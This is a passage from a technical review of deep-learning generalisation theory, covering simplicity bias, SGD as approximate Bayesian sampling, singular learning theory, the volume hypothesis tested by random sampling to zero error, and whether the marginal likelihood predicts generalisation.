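| 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 0 | Opposite signs, negative weight larger | 1/8 each |
| 0, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 0 | Never | 0 |

Coin flips would give each of the eight lists a probability of 1/8. The unit doubles this to 1/4 for each of the two uniform lists, and the number of 1s is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier proof that, for any number of inputs, every possible number of 1s is equally likely. With seven inputs, the unit outputs 0 on all 128 inputs with probability 1/128, whereas coin flips on the 127 nonzero inputs would do so with probability $6 \times 10^{-39}$. The earlier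 work also proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks this bias grows stronger with each added layer.

### Seven inputs and 10³⁸ functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior of a small MLP with seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. There are $N = 2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, ways to label the 128 inputs, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion weight settings and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The function of rank $r$ had a probability close to

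$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln N} = \frac{1}{88.7\, r},$$

a pattern known as Zipf's law. The formula has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of 1.1 per cent and the rarest about $3 \times 10^{-41}$, a range of 39 orders of magnitude. The first million functions together receive about 16 per cent of the probability. However, ten billion samples reveal only functions with probabilities above roughly $10^{-10}$, so most of that range is an extrapolation.

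To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 digits and computed the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low if the string consists of a few repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The results were similar with other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, and with other distributions of the random weights.

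They had expected this from a bound in algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\,C(f) + b},$$

where $C(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest program that produces $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. The bound applies to many maps that are themselves simple to describe. But it doesn't prove that a map is biased, because a map that gives every function the same probability satisfies it too. The evidence for a strong bias in neural networks is therefore mainly experimental.

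A bias towards simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple. The same network generalised worse as the target became more complex, and badly when the target was random. A theorem of the type known as PAC-Bayes makes the dependence on the data explicit. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, functions drawn from the posterior have an average error ε that satisfies

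$$-\ln(1 - \varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(D)} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n - 1}.$$

Guaranteeing an error below 5 per cent from 10,000 examples with δ = 0.05 requires $P(D)$, the probability that a random network fits the training set, to be at least $10^{-217}$. Coin flips would match 10,000 binary labels with probability $10^{-3010}$. The prior must therefore make the true labels far more probable than random ones, but random networks may still almost never fit them.

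The theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior. To apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the zero-error region of weight space nearly uniformly.

### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption by training the same network from fresh random weights between 10,000 and 1,000,000 times per setting and counting how often each function appeared. In their main experiment, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run ended at the first epoch with 100 per cent training accuracy. They identified each function by the labels the network gave to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. Only about one in $10^{25}$ of these makes three errors or fewer.

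For comparison, Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process, the limit of a very wide network. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of both the runs and the posterior draws. For these functions, the frequency in the runs was typically within a factor of ten of the frequency in the draws. In all, 913 functions appeared in both. For the second row of the table, they repeated the experiment with 50 test images and randomised 20 per cent of the training labels.

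| Training labels | Test error, trained networks | Test error, posterior | Training runs ending at shared functions | Posterior draws that were shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| 20% random | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

With correct labels, the agreement also held for four other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for an MLP on 301 radar measurements. The agreement became closer with more training data.

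With 20 per cent random labels, the agreement between training and the posterior largely broke down. Training still found almost all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of the runs ended at functions that no posterior draw produced, and the average error was more than twice as high. Mingard and colleagues explain this by the size of the architecture's bias towards simple functions. They picture each function as a basin in weight space. Its posterior probability is proportional to the basin's volume, and how often the optimiser finds it is proportional to the size of the set of starting points that lead into the basin. If volumes differ by twenty orders of magnitude, an optimiser would need an extreme bias of its own to reverse their order. Random labels rule out the simple functions, and the remaining basins differ much less in volume, so the optimiser's own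 bias has more effect on which functions it finds.

Those tendencies also appeared with correct labels. With the Adam optimiser and log loss, test error was 1.13 per cent for batches of 32, 2.20 for 128 and 2.67 for 512. Quadrupling the step size for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14 per cent, and the frequencies of the most common functions then closely matched those for batches of 128. With squared error, larger batches improved generalisation instead. Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order effects because they change the error by a percentage point or two, while a typical function that fits the training data gets half the test images wrong.

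Neyshabur and colleagues' remark about the vast majority of zero-error solutions is right if one counts functions, because nearly all functions that fit the training set are useless on other data. But the Gaussian-process estimate suggests that, at least for this task, most weight settings that fit the training set generalise well.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

All these networks had a strong simplicity bias, so something else they had in common might explain their success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by changing $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation of the random weights in a deep tanh network. If $\sigma_w$ is small, the hidden values of two similar inputs grow more alike from layer to layer. If it is large, small differences between the inputs grow until the two outputs are practically unrelated, so a random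 network in this chaotic regime computes an irregular function.

They returned to the seven-input problem, training a network with ten layers of 40 units on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fitted them all, then testing it on the other 64. With $\sigma_w = 1$, the network predicted simple targets well. With $\sigma_w = 8$, it predicted them much less well. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

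The surprise is that the chaotic network still had a strong bias. Its simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions of complexity $C$ grows as $2^C$, and a bias has to overcome that growth to be useful. If $P(f)$ is proportional to $2^{-aC}$, the total probability of all functions with complexity $C$ is proportional to

$$2^{C} \times 2^{-aC} = 2^{(1-a)C}.$$

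With $a = 1$, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. With $a = 0.9$, functions of complexity 128 are together about 7,000 times as likely as those near zero. The network with $\sigma_w = 1$ had a nearly flat distribution over complexity, while the chaotic one produced mostly complex functions.

The cancellation also explains why extra capacity does little harm. Mingard, Rees and colleagues discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a chosen complexity, then raised the limit. Once the limit passed the complexity of the target function, error grew steadily for a learner that picks at random among functions that fit the training data. The error of the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ hardly changed, because training rarely produced the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

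They could also predict the complexity of the functions SGD would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits $n$ random training examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For ε = 0.1 and $n = 64$, this is about 1 in 850, so such a function is as probable as the true one after training only if its prior probability is about 850 times as high. Multiplying this factor by the prior at each level of complexity gave a distribution over complexity that matched 1,000 SGD runs well for both values of $\sigma_w$.

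On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger $\sigma_w$ and more layers again raised the test error of tanh MLPs that fitted their training sets completely. The cause is less certain here, because a larger $\sigma_w$ also means larger starting weights, which can harm generalisation in other ways. For a ReLU network without biases, the prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the same at every scale, because rescaling the weights doesn't change any predicted class. The prior therefore can't explain why large starting weights made Liu and colleagues' ReLU MLP grok on MNIST. In the seven-input problem, though, a calculation that leaves out gradient descent predicted the results at both scales, which is good evidence that the prior was responsible there.

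### Volume without the Gaussian approximation

MacKay's Occam factor also measures volume in weight space, but it assumes a Gaussian peak and fails where solutions form curved valleys. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the best network in a large search had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data. The paper suggests that the Gaussian estimate may miss how quickly the accessible volume grows with width. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which measures the volume without the Gaussian approximation.

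Let $K(w)$ be the expected error at weights $w$ minus the lowest expected error the network can reach, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability that $K(w) < \varepsilon$. The theory describes how fast $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ falls. For example, a network might have two weights with a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

If $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the near-optimal weights form a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and its area is proportional to ε. If $K = w_1^2w_2^2$, they form a cross along the two axes, because either weight can be large as long as the other is close to zero. The cross takes up a share

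$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Big(1 + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

This second case arises in the network $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ when the correct output is always zero.

| Tolerance ε | Share of the prior, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Share of the prior, $w_1^2w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc 10,000-fold but the cross only about 42-fold. In general, $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\Lambda}$, up to a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The exponent Λ, which most papers write as λ, is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the cross. For a model with $k$ weights and positive curvature in every direction, it is $k/2$. It can be much smaller for models with flat or crossing sets of solutions.

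This exponent enters the marginal likelihood directly. Relative to the best fit, a weight setting contributes about $e^{-nK(w)}$ to the probability of $n$ examples. That factor is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 where it is well above, so the average over the prior is roughly $V(1/n)$. Hence

$$-\log P(D) \approx n \times (\text{lowest error}) + \Lambda \log n.$$

For a model with curvature in every direction, the penalty is $\frac{k}{2}\log n$, as in the Bayesian information criterion, where $k$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of examples. Singular learning theory replaces $k/2$ with Λ. With 10,000 examples, the volumes in the table give a penalty of about 9.4 for the disc and 2.9 for the cross, although both models have two weights.

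When predictions are averaged over the posterior, their expected excess error is about $\Lambda/n$, the amount by which one more example increases the penalty. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, $k/2n$ would be 10, which is useless as a prediction of test error. If $\Lambda$ were 500, the excess would be 0.01.

Different regions of a single network's weight space can have different learning coefficients Λ. If a function needs only a few hidden units, the output weight of a spare unit can be zero, and its input weights can then take any value. This freedom lowers Λ, so the posterior favours regions that leave many weights unused, and may do so even when they fit slightly worse. For example, if one region has an error 0.01 higher per example than another but a Λ lower by 5, the posterior favours it as long as $0.01\,n < 5\log n$, which holds up to about 4,200 examples.

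### Does volume decide where training ends?

Watanabe's results describe the posterior as the number of examples goes to infinity with the network fixed. But an overparameterised network has fewer examples than weights, and SGD produces one weight setting rather than a posterior. Supporters of the theory cite work by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues as evidence that SGD and the posterior favour the same functions. A reviewer of *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a post by a co-author of that work, describes training as sampling from the starting distribution, conditioned on an optimal fit, and calls this model "kind-of-silly" but basically accurate. Nobody has proved that the model holds for ordinary networks, however, and the experiments compared how often functions occurred, not learning coefficients.

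Volume alone would also give absurd results in some cases. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, studied Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise) with a weight decay that shrinks to zero. In linear networks, the volume of equivalent weight settings favours functions of low rank, which might help generalisation. In ReLU networks, it favours inactive units, and for some losses this effect is so strong that the network ends up computing zero whatever the data, an outcome they call "heat death". Ordinary training doesn't end this way, so it can't be sampling by volume over an unlimited range of weights. The Oxford group's prior avoids the problem because the starting distribution limits the size of the weights.

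The posterior estimates depend on a Gaussian process that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Finite width alone does not seem to be a serious problem, since Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that Gaussian-process predictions closely matched SGD in their 40-unit networks. Changes in the hidden layers during training matter more. Mingard (2025) states in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that the agreement requires all weights except those of the last layer to stay near their starting values.

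When Mingard repeated the comparison with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process and the trained networks had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the trained networks. Mingard attributes this difference to features learned during training and concludes that $P(f)$ "is not sufficient to understand generalisation".

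The thesis also reports a large gap between posterior draws and trained networks without any feature learning. For a chaotic tanh MLP on MNIST with $\sigma_w = 5$, the average error was 41 per cent for single posterior draws and 9.8 per cent for trained networks. A majority vote over many posterior draws would have had an error of about 10 per cent. Training therefore behaved like the average of the posterior rather than a draw from it. The prior still determined that average, but gradient descent removed most of the random variation around it, which greatly reduced the error because the prior was weak.

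### Functions known only by 100 labels

Two networks that agree on 100 test images may disagree on others, so each "function" in these experiments is a large family of functions. Mingard and colleagues chose such small test sets because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed. They repeated the comparison with other test images and again found close agreement.

They also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so one can estimate the frequency of a whole list of labels by multiplying the error rates of the individual images. This lets the results extend to larger test sets, but it also makes the agreement across 913 functions less impressive than it sounds. Much of that agreement arises because the two methods misclassify the same images at similar rates. The tasks were easy and had only two classes, so few images were difficult. On CIFAR-10,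 which has more difficult images, the match was much weaker.

### Tasks that need complex functions

Averaged over all possible targets, all learners do equally badly, so the argument from simplicity holds only if real data is simple. There is some evidence that image data is. Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST digits vary in only about 15 independent ways, although each image has 784 pixels.

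In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which the bias hurts performance. They used an algorithm to design the nonlinear function σ as a chain of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with σ fixed, starting each time from new random weights and a new split of the data, and an outer loop adjusted σ to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

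For image classification with a small MLP, the search barely improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant that practitioners already use. When the network instead had to predict the same classes as numbers, for instance outputting 7 for a picture of a seven, the search found irregular activation functions. Networks that used them computed more complex functions, and accuracy rose with complexity. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary MLPs generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned activation functions closed the gap. In such data, a small change in one input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learned activation functions could also eliminate grokking, which suggests that the delay in generalisation comes partly from a mismatch between the architecture and the task.

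These results count against the claim that simplicity is always useful, but they support the view that architecture matters. Changing σ while keeping the training method the same changed both the complexity of the learned functions and their accuracy. An MLP's preference for simple functions therefore depends partly on its design. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at ReLU through trial and error on popular tasks such as image classification.

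A simple function can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features of the data. Such a solution can do well on held-out examples from the same source, which is the usual measure of generalisation, and still fail on data collected elsewhere. A posterior that favours simple functions would favour this kind of solution too.

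## Do randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

Removing the optimiser is the most direct way to measure what the architecture contributes to generalisation. Random sampling to zero error, which most papers call Guess and Check, draws all the weights at random and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly. It uses no gradients and accepts any network that fits, so any tendency of the accepted networks to generalise must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. If trained networks generalise better on average, training also contributes.

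This is also a Bayesian test. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, describe the accepted networks as draws from the posterior under a 0-1 likelihood, which is 1 if a network classifies every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. This is the noise-free posterior of the previous section, with weights in place of functions. The draws are exact at any width, so the method does not need the Gaussian-process approximation that Mingard and colleagues used. For example, if the only training example for the previous section's single unit is $(1,1)$ labelled 1, half of all random weight settings fit that example, so $P(D) = 1/2$, and three quarters of those also output 1 on $(0,1)$.

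Direct sampling is slow because finding one network that fits the data takes $1/P(D)$ draws on average. Coin flips would match 32 binary labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Random networks can match them more often, but the number of draws needed still grows so fast with the size of the training set that direct sampling has rarely gone beyond a few dozen examples.

The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings with zero training error, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues named the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They tested it by comparing randomly sampled networks with SGD-trained ones that had a similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and found similar test accuracy. They concluded that the architecture was the main reason for good generalisation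 and that the bias of SGD was secondary.

### The effect of poor starting weights

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a far larger range than usual. The scale of the weights makes no difference to random sampling in a ReLU network without biases, but it strongly affects SGD. Large weights make the network's outputs so large that the log loss is almost zero as soon as every example is classified correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stalls with the decision boundary still close to some examples.

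Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks by each method, using a small convolutional network and 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. They trained the SGD networks for 60 epochs, without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling to zero error | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

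They also started SGD from 500 randomly sampled networks that already had zero classification error on the training set. SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 per cent, so it must have moved them to better solutions among those that fit the training set.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a fit. Random sampling accepts a network that only just gets its last training example right, while SGD on log loss keeps widening the margin. A Bayesian could instead use a likelihood based on log loss, which would favour wider margins if the prior kept the weights moderate. The result therefore counts against the 0-1 posterior but not every posterior. The margin probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because after a single epoch from standard starting weights, SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of the sampled networks but higher test accuracy at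 the same loss.

Contrary to what Neyshabur and colleagues had expected, the sampled networks still did far better than chance, which is 50 per cent on this task.

### Width and depth

If the architecture explains why wide networks generalise, randomly sampled networks that fit the data should also generalise better when they are wider. Peleg and Hein tested this with their convolutional network, a small residual network and a five-layer MLP, using up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Wider networks had higher test accuracy when trained with SGD. Width hardly affected the test accuracy of randomly sampled networks that fitted the data, or the probability that a random network fitted it.

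Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helps randomly sampled networks generalise. Their result differs from Peleg and Hein's because the two groups adjusted the loss for the size of the weights in different ways. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of the overall sizes of its weight matrices. This product overstates how steeply the output can change, and can overstate it more in wider networks, so the adjusted losses are not comparable across widths. Peleg and Hein divided by the steepest slope they measured at the training and test images. At a fixed value of this adjusted loss, the sampled networks became less accurate as width increased. Because the choice of adjustment can reverse the conclusion, Peleg and Hein relied on plain average accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

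Extra depth affected both methods similarly. Deeper networks always generalised worse under random sampling. Under SGD they generalised worse or about the same, and in the MLP they did worse. Randomly drawn networks were also less likely to fit the data when they were deeper. Peleg and Hein attribute the worse generalisation to the architecture, but only for training sets of this size, since deep networks often do very well with more data.

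For the easiest pair of digits, they repeated the width and depth comparisons with 128 images and saw the same trends. That is still so few images that many different functions fit them, and the optimiser can have more influence on which one is found than it would with thousands.

### Estimating volume without waiting for a fit

Methods from statistical physics can estimate the volume of parameter space occupied by networks that fit the data, even when random sampling would never find one. Physicists call the logarithm of this volume entropy. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, an early application of these methods, Ge Zhang (2022) studied a small MLP separating points on interlocking spirals. The typical network that fitted the training data had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

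Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to several tasks with a molecular-dynamics method, which moves the weights like particles under simulated forces. They estimated how much volume each level of test performance occupies at a given training loss. At low training loss, the most common level was usually at least as good as what SGD reached. Their networks for the spirals and for predicting house prices were MLPs, so this is some of the best evidence for the volume hypothesis in MLPs. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the advantage over SGD is greater in narrower networks. In one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough, which is a problem for the hypothesis as an explanation of why very wide networks generalise.

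Gradient descent may even generalise worse than a typical network that fits the data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that typical networks have a larger advantage over trained ones on tasks that produce grokking. It compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. On this account, the optimiser gets stuck in a solution that fits the data but does not generalise, although better solutions occupy more of the parameter space.

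In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested that the amount of training data could explain why Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues. They tested this on networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Random guesses would match all 600 labels with probability $10^{-600}$, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm instead of direct sampling.

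Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and accepts a move to accuracies $(A', Q')$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A, Q)}{g(A', Q')}\right).$$

With the correct $g$, the walk would visit every pair of accuracies equally often, including pairs that almost no networks have. Since $g$ is unknown, the algorithm starts with the same estimate for every pair and multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor $f$ at every step, which makes the walk less likely to return to that pair. Once the visits are roughly even, it replaces $f$ with $\sqrt f$, so later corrections are smaller. If one pair of accuracies has a million times as many networks as another, the visits even out only when the two estimates differ by a factor of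 about a million.

Pakman and colleagues then looked up the test accuracy at which networks with zero training error were most numerous. The number of such networks falls so steeply on either side of this peak that one drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it. For their base network on MNIST, they found the following test accuracies.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | Gap in points | SGD |
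|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 81.7% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. Random sampling achieved 38 per cent of gradient descent's improvement over guessing with 30 images, and 83 per cent with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data increase. The peaks also narrowed with more data, which means the networks that fitted had more similar accuracies.

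But across three architectures and two data sets (MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST), networks trained by full-batch gradient descent were still 5 to 14 points more accurate than randomly drawn ones at 600 images. The gap did not always shrink with more images. For the deeper network on MNIST, it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600, although the trained networks' accuracy varied by several points between runs.

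The trend also depends on how one measures it. In the table, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. By this ratio, gradient descent's advantage grew with more data for all three architectures on MNIST, but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The experiments show that random sampling improves quickly with more data, but not that it would eventually catch up.

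Training set size probably can't explain the whole disagreement either, because the sizes Yang and colleagues used overlap with the range that Pakman and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues used 40 points for the spirals, 250 images for MNIST and 730 houses for the price task. The two groups also used different networks and defined a fit differently. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, which can be stricter than classifying every example correctly.

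Pakman and colleagues tested only small convolutional networks, though 75,904 of the base network's 75,958 weights are in fully connected layers. A more important difference from ordinary MLPs may be that each weight can take only two values, which rules out small adjustments and means gradient descent needs a special procedure to train the networks. The direct evidence for ordinary MLPs comes from Peleg and Hein, who favour the optimiser as the explanation for generalisation, and from Ge Zhang and Yang and colleagues, who favour the volume of weight space occupied by solutions that generalise.

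### Why a random fit can generalise at all

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that random sampling generalises if a sufficiently small network could have produced the labels. Call this small network the teacher, and let $p$ be the probability that a random large network computes exactly the same function. If $p$ is below 1/2, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, random sampling finds a network with test error below ε once the number of training examples exceeds

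$$n = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{p} + 3\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a random network matches the teacher with probability $p$, a match takes about $1/p$ draws on average. Any network that matches the teacher fits the data, so the sampler picks from roughly the first $1/p$ functions drawn, and these do not depend on the training set. A function with error above $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ training examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that any of the roughly $1/p$ functions has error above $\varepsilon$ and still fits the data is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$, which is small once $n$ is well above $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$.

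It remains to show that $p$ is not too small. Consider networks with one hidden layer and no biases, $d$ inputs, and weights that can take $Q$ values including zero. The teacher has $H^*$ hidden units and the large network has $H$. The large network computes the teacher's function if $H^*$ of its units copy the teacher's and all the others have an output weight of zero. The input weights of those silent units can take any value, so

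$$p \ge Q^{-(dH^* + H)}.$$

With 100 inputs, a teacher of 5 units, and a network of 1,000 units whose weights can each take four values, only 1,500 of the network's 101,000 weights need particular values to reproduce the teacher. About 42,000 examples then guarantee an error below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whereas a bound that counts every weight would require 2.8 million. Doubling the network's width raises these requirements to about 70,000 and 5.6 million examples respectively.

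In deeper MLPs the requirement grows faster with width, because each copied unit must also have zero weights from all the extra units in the layer below. Giving every unit its own adjustable scale restores the slower growth, because setting that one scale to zero turns the unit off.

This is a provable form of the simplicity bias described in the previous section, but it assumes that a small teacher exists and that the labels have no noise. Nobody knows how large a teacher real images would need. Buzaglo and colleagues also covered continuous weights for networks with one hidden layer, replacing the limit on the number of values a weight can take with a margin assumption. On generic data, the margin was so small that the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

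Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to ReLU MLPs of any depth with continuous weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. With continuous weights, the chance of copying a teacher exactly is zero, so they let each copied weight vary slightly. They switch off the extra units with strongly negative biases, which leaves most of the other weights free. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can approximate the target closely, then a random fit of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error of at most about

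$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here the error is the probability that a prediction misses the target by more than a small tolerance. A count of all the weights would put roughly $W^2D$ in the numerator.

They also allow some wrong labels, but the guarantee then weakens quickly. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of the order of $W$ times that fraction. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1 per cent wrong labels, that is of the order of 10, which gives no guarantee because an error probability can never exceed 1.

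These theorems put an upper limit on the error of randomly drawn networks that fit the data. They don't compare random sampling with gradient descent, which may need far fewer examples.

### A case where gradient descent is necessary

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that random sampling can fail to generalise where gradient descent succeeds. The proof is for matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements.

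In a two-layer network, each entry of the product matrix is a sum over the hidden units of products of two random weights. As the width grows, the entries approach independent Gaussians by the central limit theorem. Fitting the observed entries then gives no information about the missing ones, so a randomly drawn network that fits the data does no better than one drawn without using the data. The difference in performance between the two shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. By contrast, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case if the measurements are informative enough.

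Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, so it comes close to rank one. If the unknown matrix has rank one, a deep random product that fits the measurements will almost certainly be close to it, and the probability that it isn't falls in proportion to one over the depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, randomly drawn networks generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased, as the theorems predict.

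Peleg and Hein found that randomly sampled networks generalised worse as depth increased. The two results are compatible because depth changes the prior, and whether that change helps depends on the target. The theorem on depth covers only rank-one targets and linear networks whose weights are normalised so that their product keeps a constant size.

The theorem on width allows nonlinear functions such as tanh, but not ReLU, and it holds the required closeness of fit constant as the width grows. It also has little bearing on images, because Alexander and colleagues treat each column of the matrix as a network's output on a separate input, and these inputs are all perpendicular. For tanh, a wide random network's outputs on perpendicular inputs are unrelated. Two pictures of the same digit overlap heavily, so the outputs on them are correlated and fitting one label affects the prediction for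 the other. This is how the very wide networks in Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian-process estimates could generalise well even though wide matrix factorisations cannot.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use ordinary MLPs with continuous weights and thousands of training examples. Existing volume estimates use at most several hundred examples, and the longest run by Pakman and colleagues took 645 hours. Mingard and colleagues reached 10,000 images, but only by replacing the finite network with an infinitely wide one.

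Random sampling should also draw weights from the same distribution that training starts from, at a scale where SGD trains properly. Peleg and Hein's comparison with standard starting weights meets this condition for small training sets. Both methods should also have to reach the same training loss, adjusted for the size of the weights, so that networks that barely fit the data are not compared with networks that fit it by a wide margin.

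Letting many sampled networks vote on each test image would also help, since a vote would have closed almost the whole gap in Mingard's experiment with a chaotic MLP. If the same happened here, training's advantage would come from removing the random variation between draws.

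## Does the marginal likelihood predict generalisation?

A randomly drawn network fits the training set with probability $P(D)$, which is the marginal likelihood under a 0-1 likelihood. Random sampling tests how well the networks that fit predict new data, whereas MacKay's framework compares models by the marginal likelihood itself. The model with the higher value should usually generalise better. If this holds widely, the framework helps explain which networks generalise. Otherwise, it is a good way to set a penalty but explains little about networks trained without one.

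The marginal likelihood clearly distinguishes true labels from random ones and is usually a good guide for choosing decay constants. It is much less reliable for predicting which architectures will generalise better.

### True labels and random labels

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, repeated the randomisation test of Zhang and colleagues with a model simple enough for them to estimate its marginal likelihood. The model was logistic regression with 785 parameters, trained on 800 MNIST images of zeros and ones. With little regularisation, it memorised random labels perfectly, but when trained on the true labels it classified new images well.

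In MacKay's Gaussian approximation,

$$-\log P(D) \approx M(w_{MP}) + \tfrac12\sum_i \log\frac{\lambda_i + \alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $M$ is now the total log loss plus weight decay. Coin flips would match 800 binary labels with probability $2^{-800}$, which makes $-\log P(D)$ equal to 555. The trained model is more plausible than coin flips only if its own total is below 555.

With random labels, the total stayed above 555 for every decay constant. With true labels, it fell below 555 over a range of α and was lowest at the α that gave the lowest log loss on new images.

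But when α was very small, the marginal likelihood was far lower for the model than for coin flips, even with true labels, although the model still classified new images accurately. The model was badly overconfident, so its log loss on new images was also high. In this experiment the marginal likelihood tracked the quality of the predicted probabilities rather than the accuracy, yet the accuracy of barely regularised models most needs explaining.

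Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, found the same pattern with a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process can fit CIFAR-10 images with random labels and still generalise when the labels are correct, and its marginal likelihood falls as more labels are wrong. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can memorise noise. However, these experiments change the data but not the model, so they don't show that the marginal likelihood can be used to tell a good model from a bad one.

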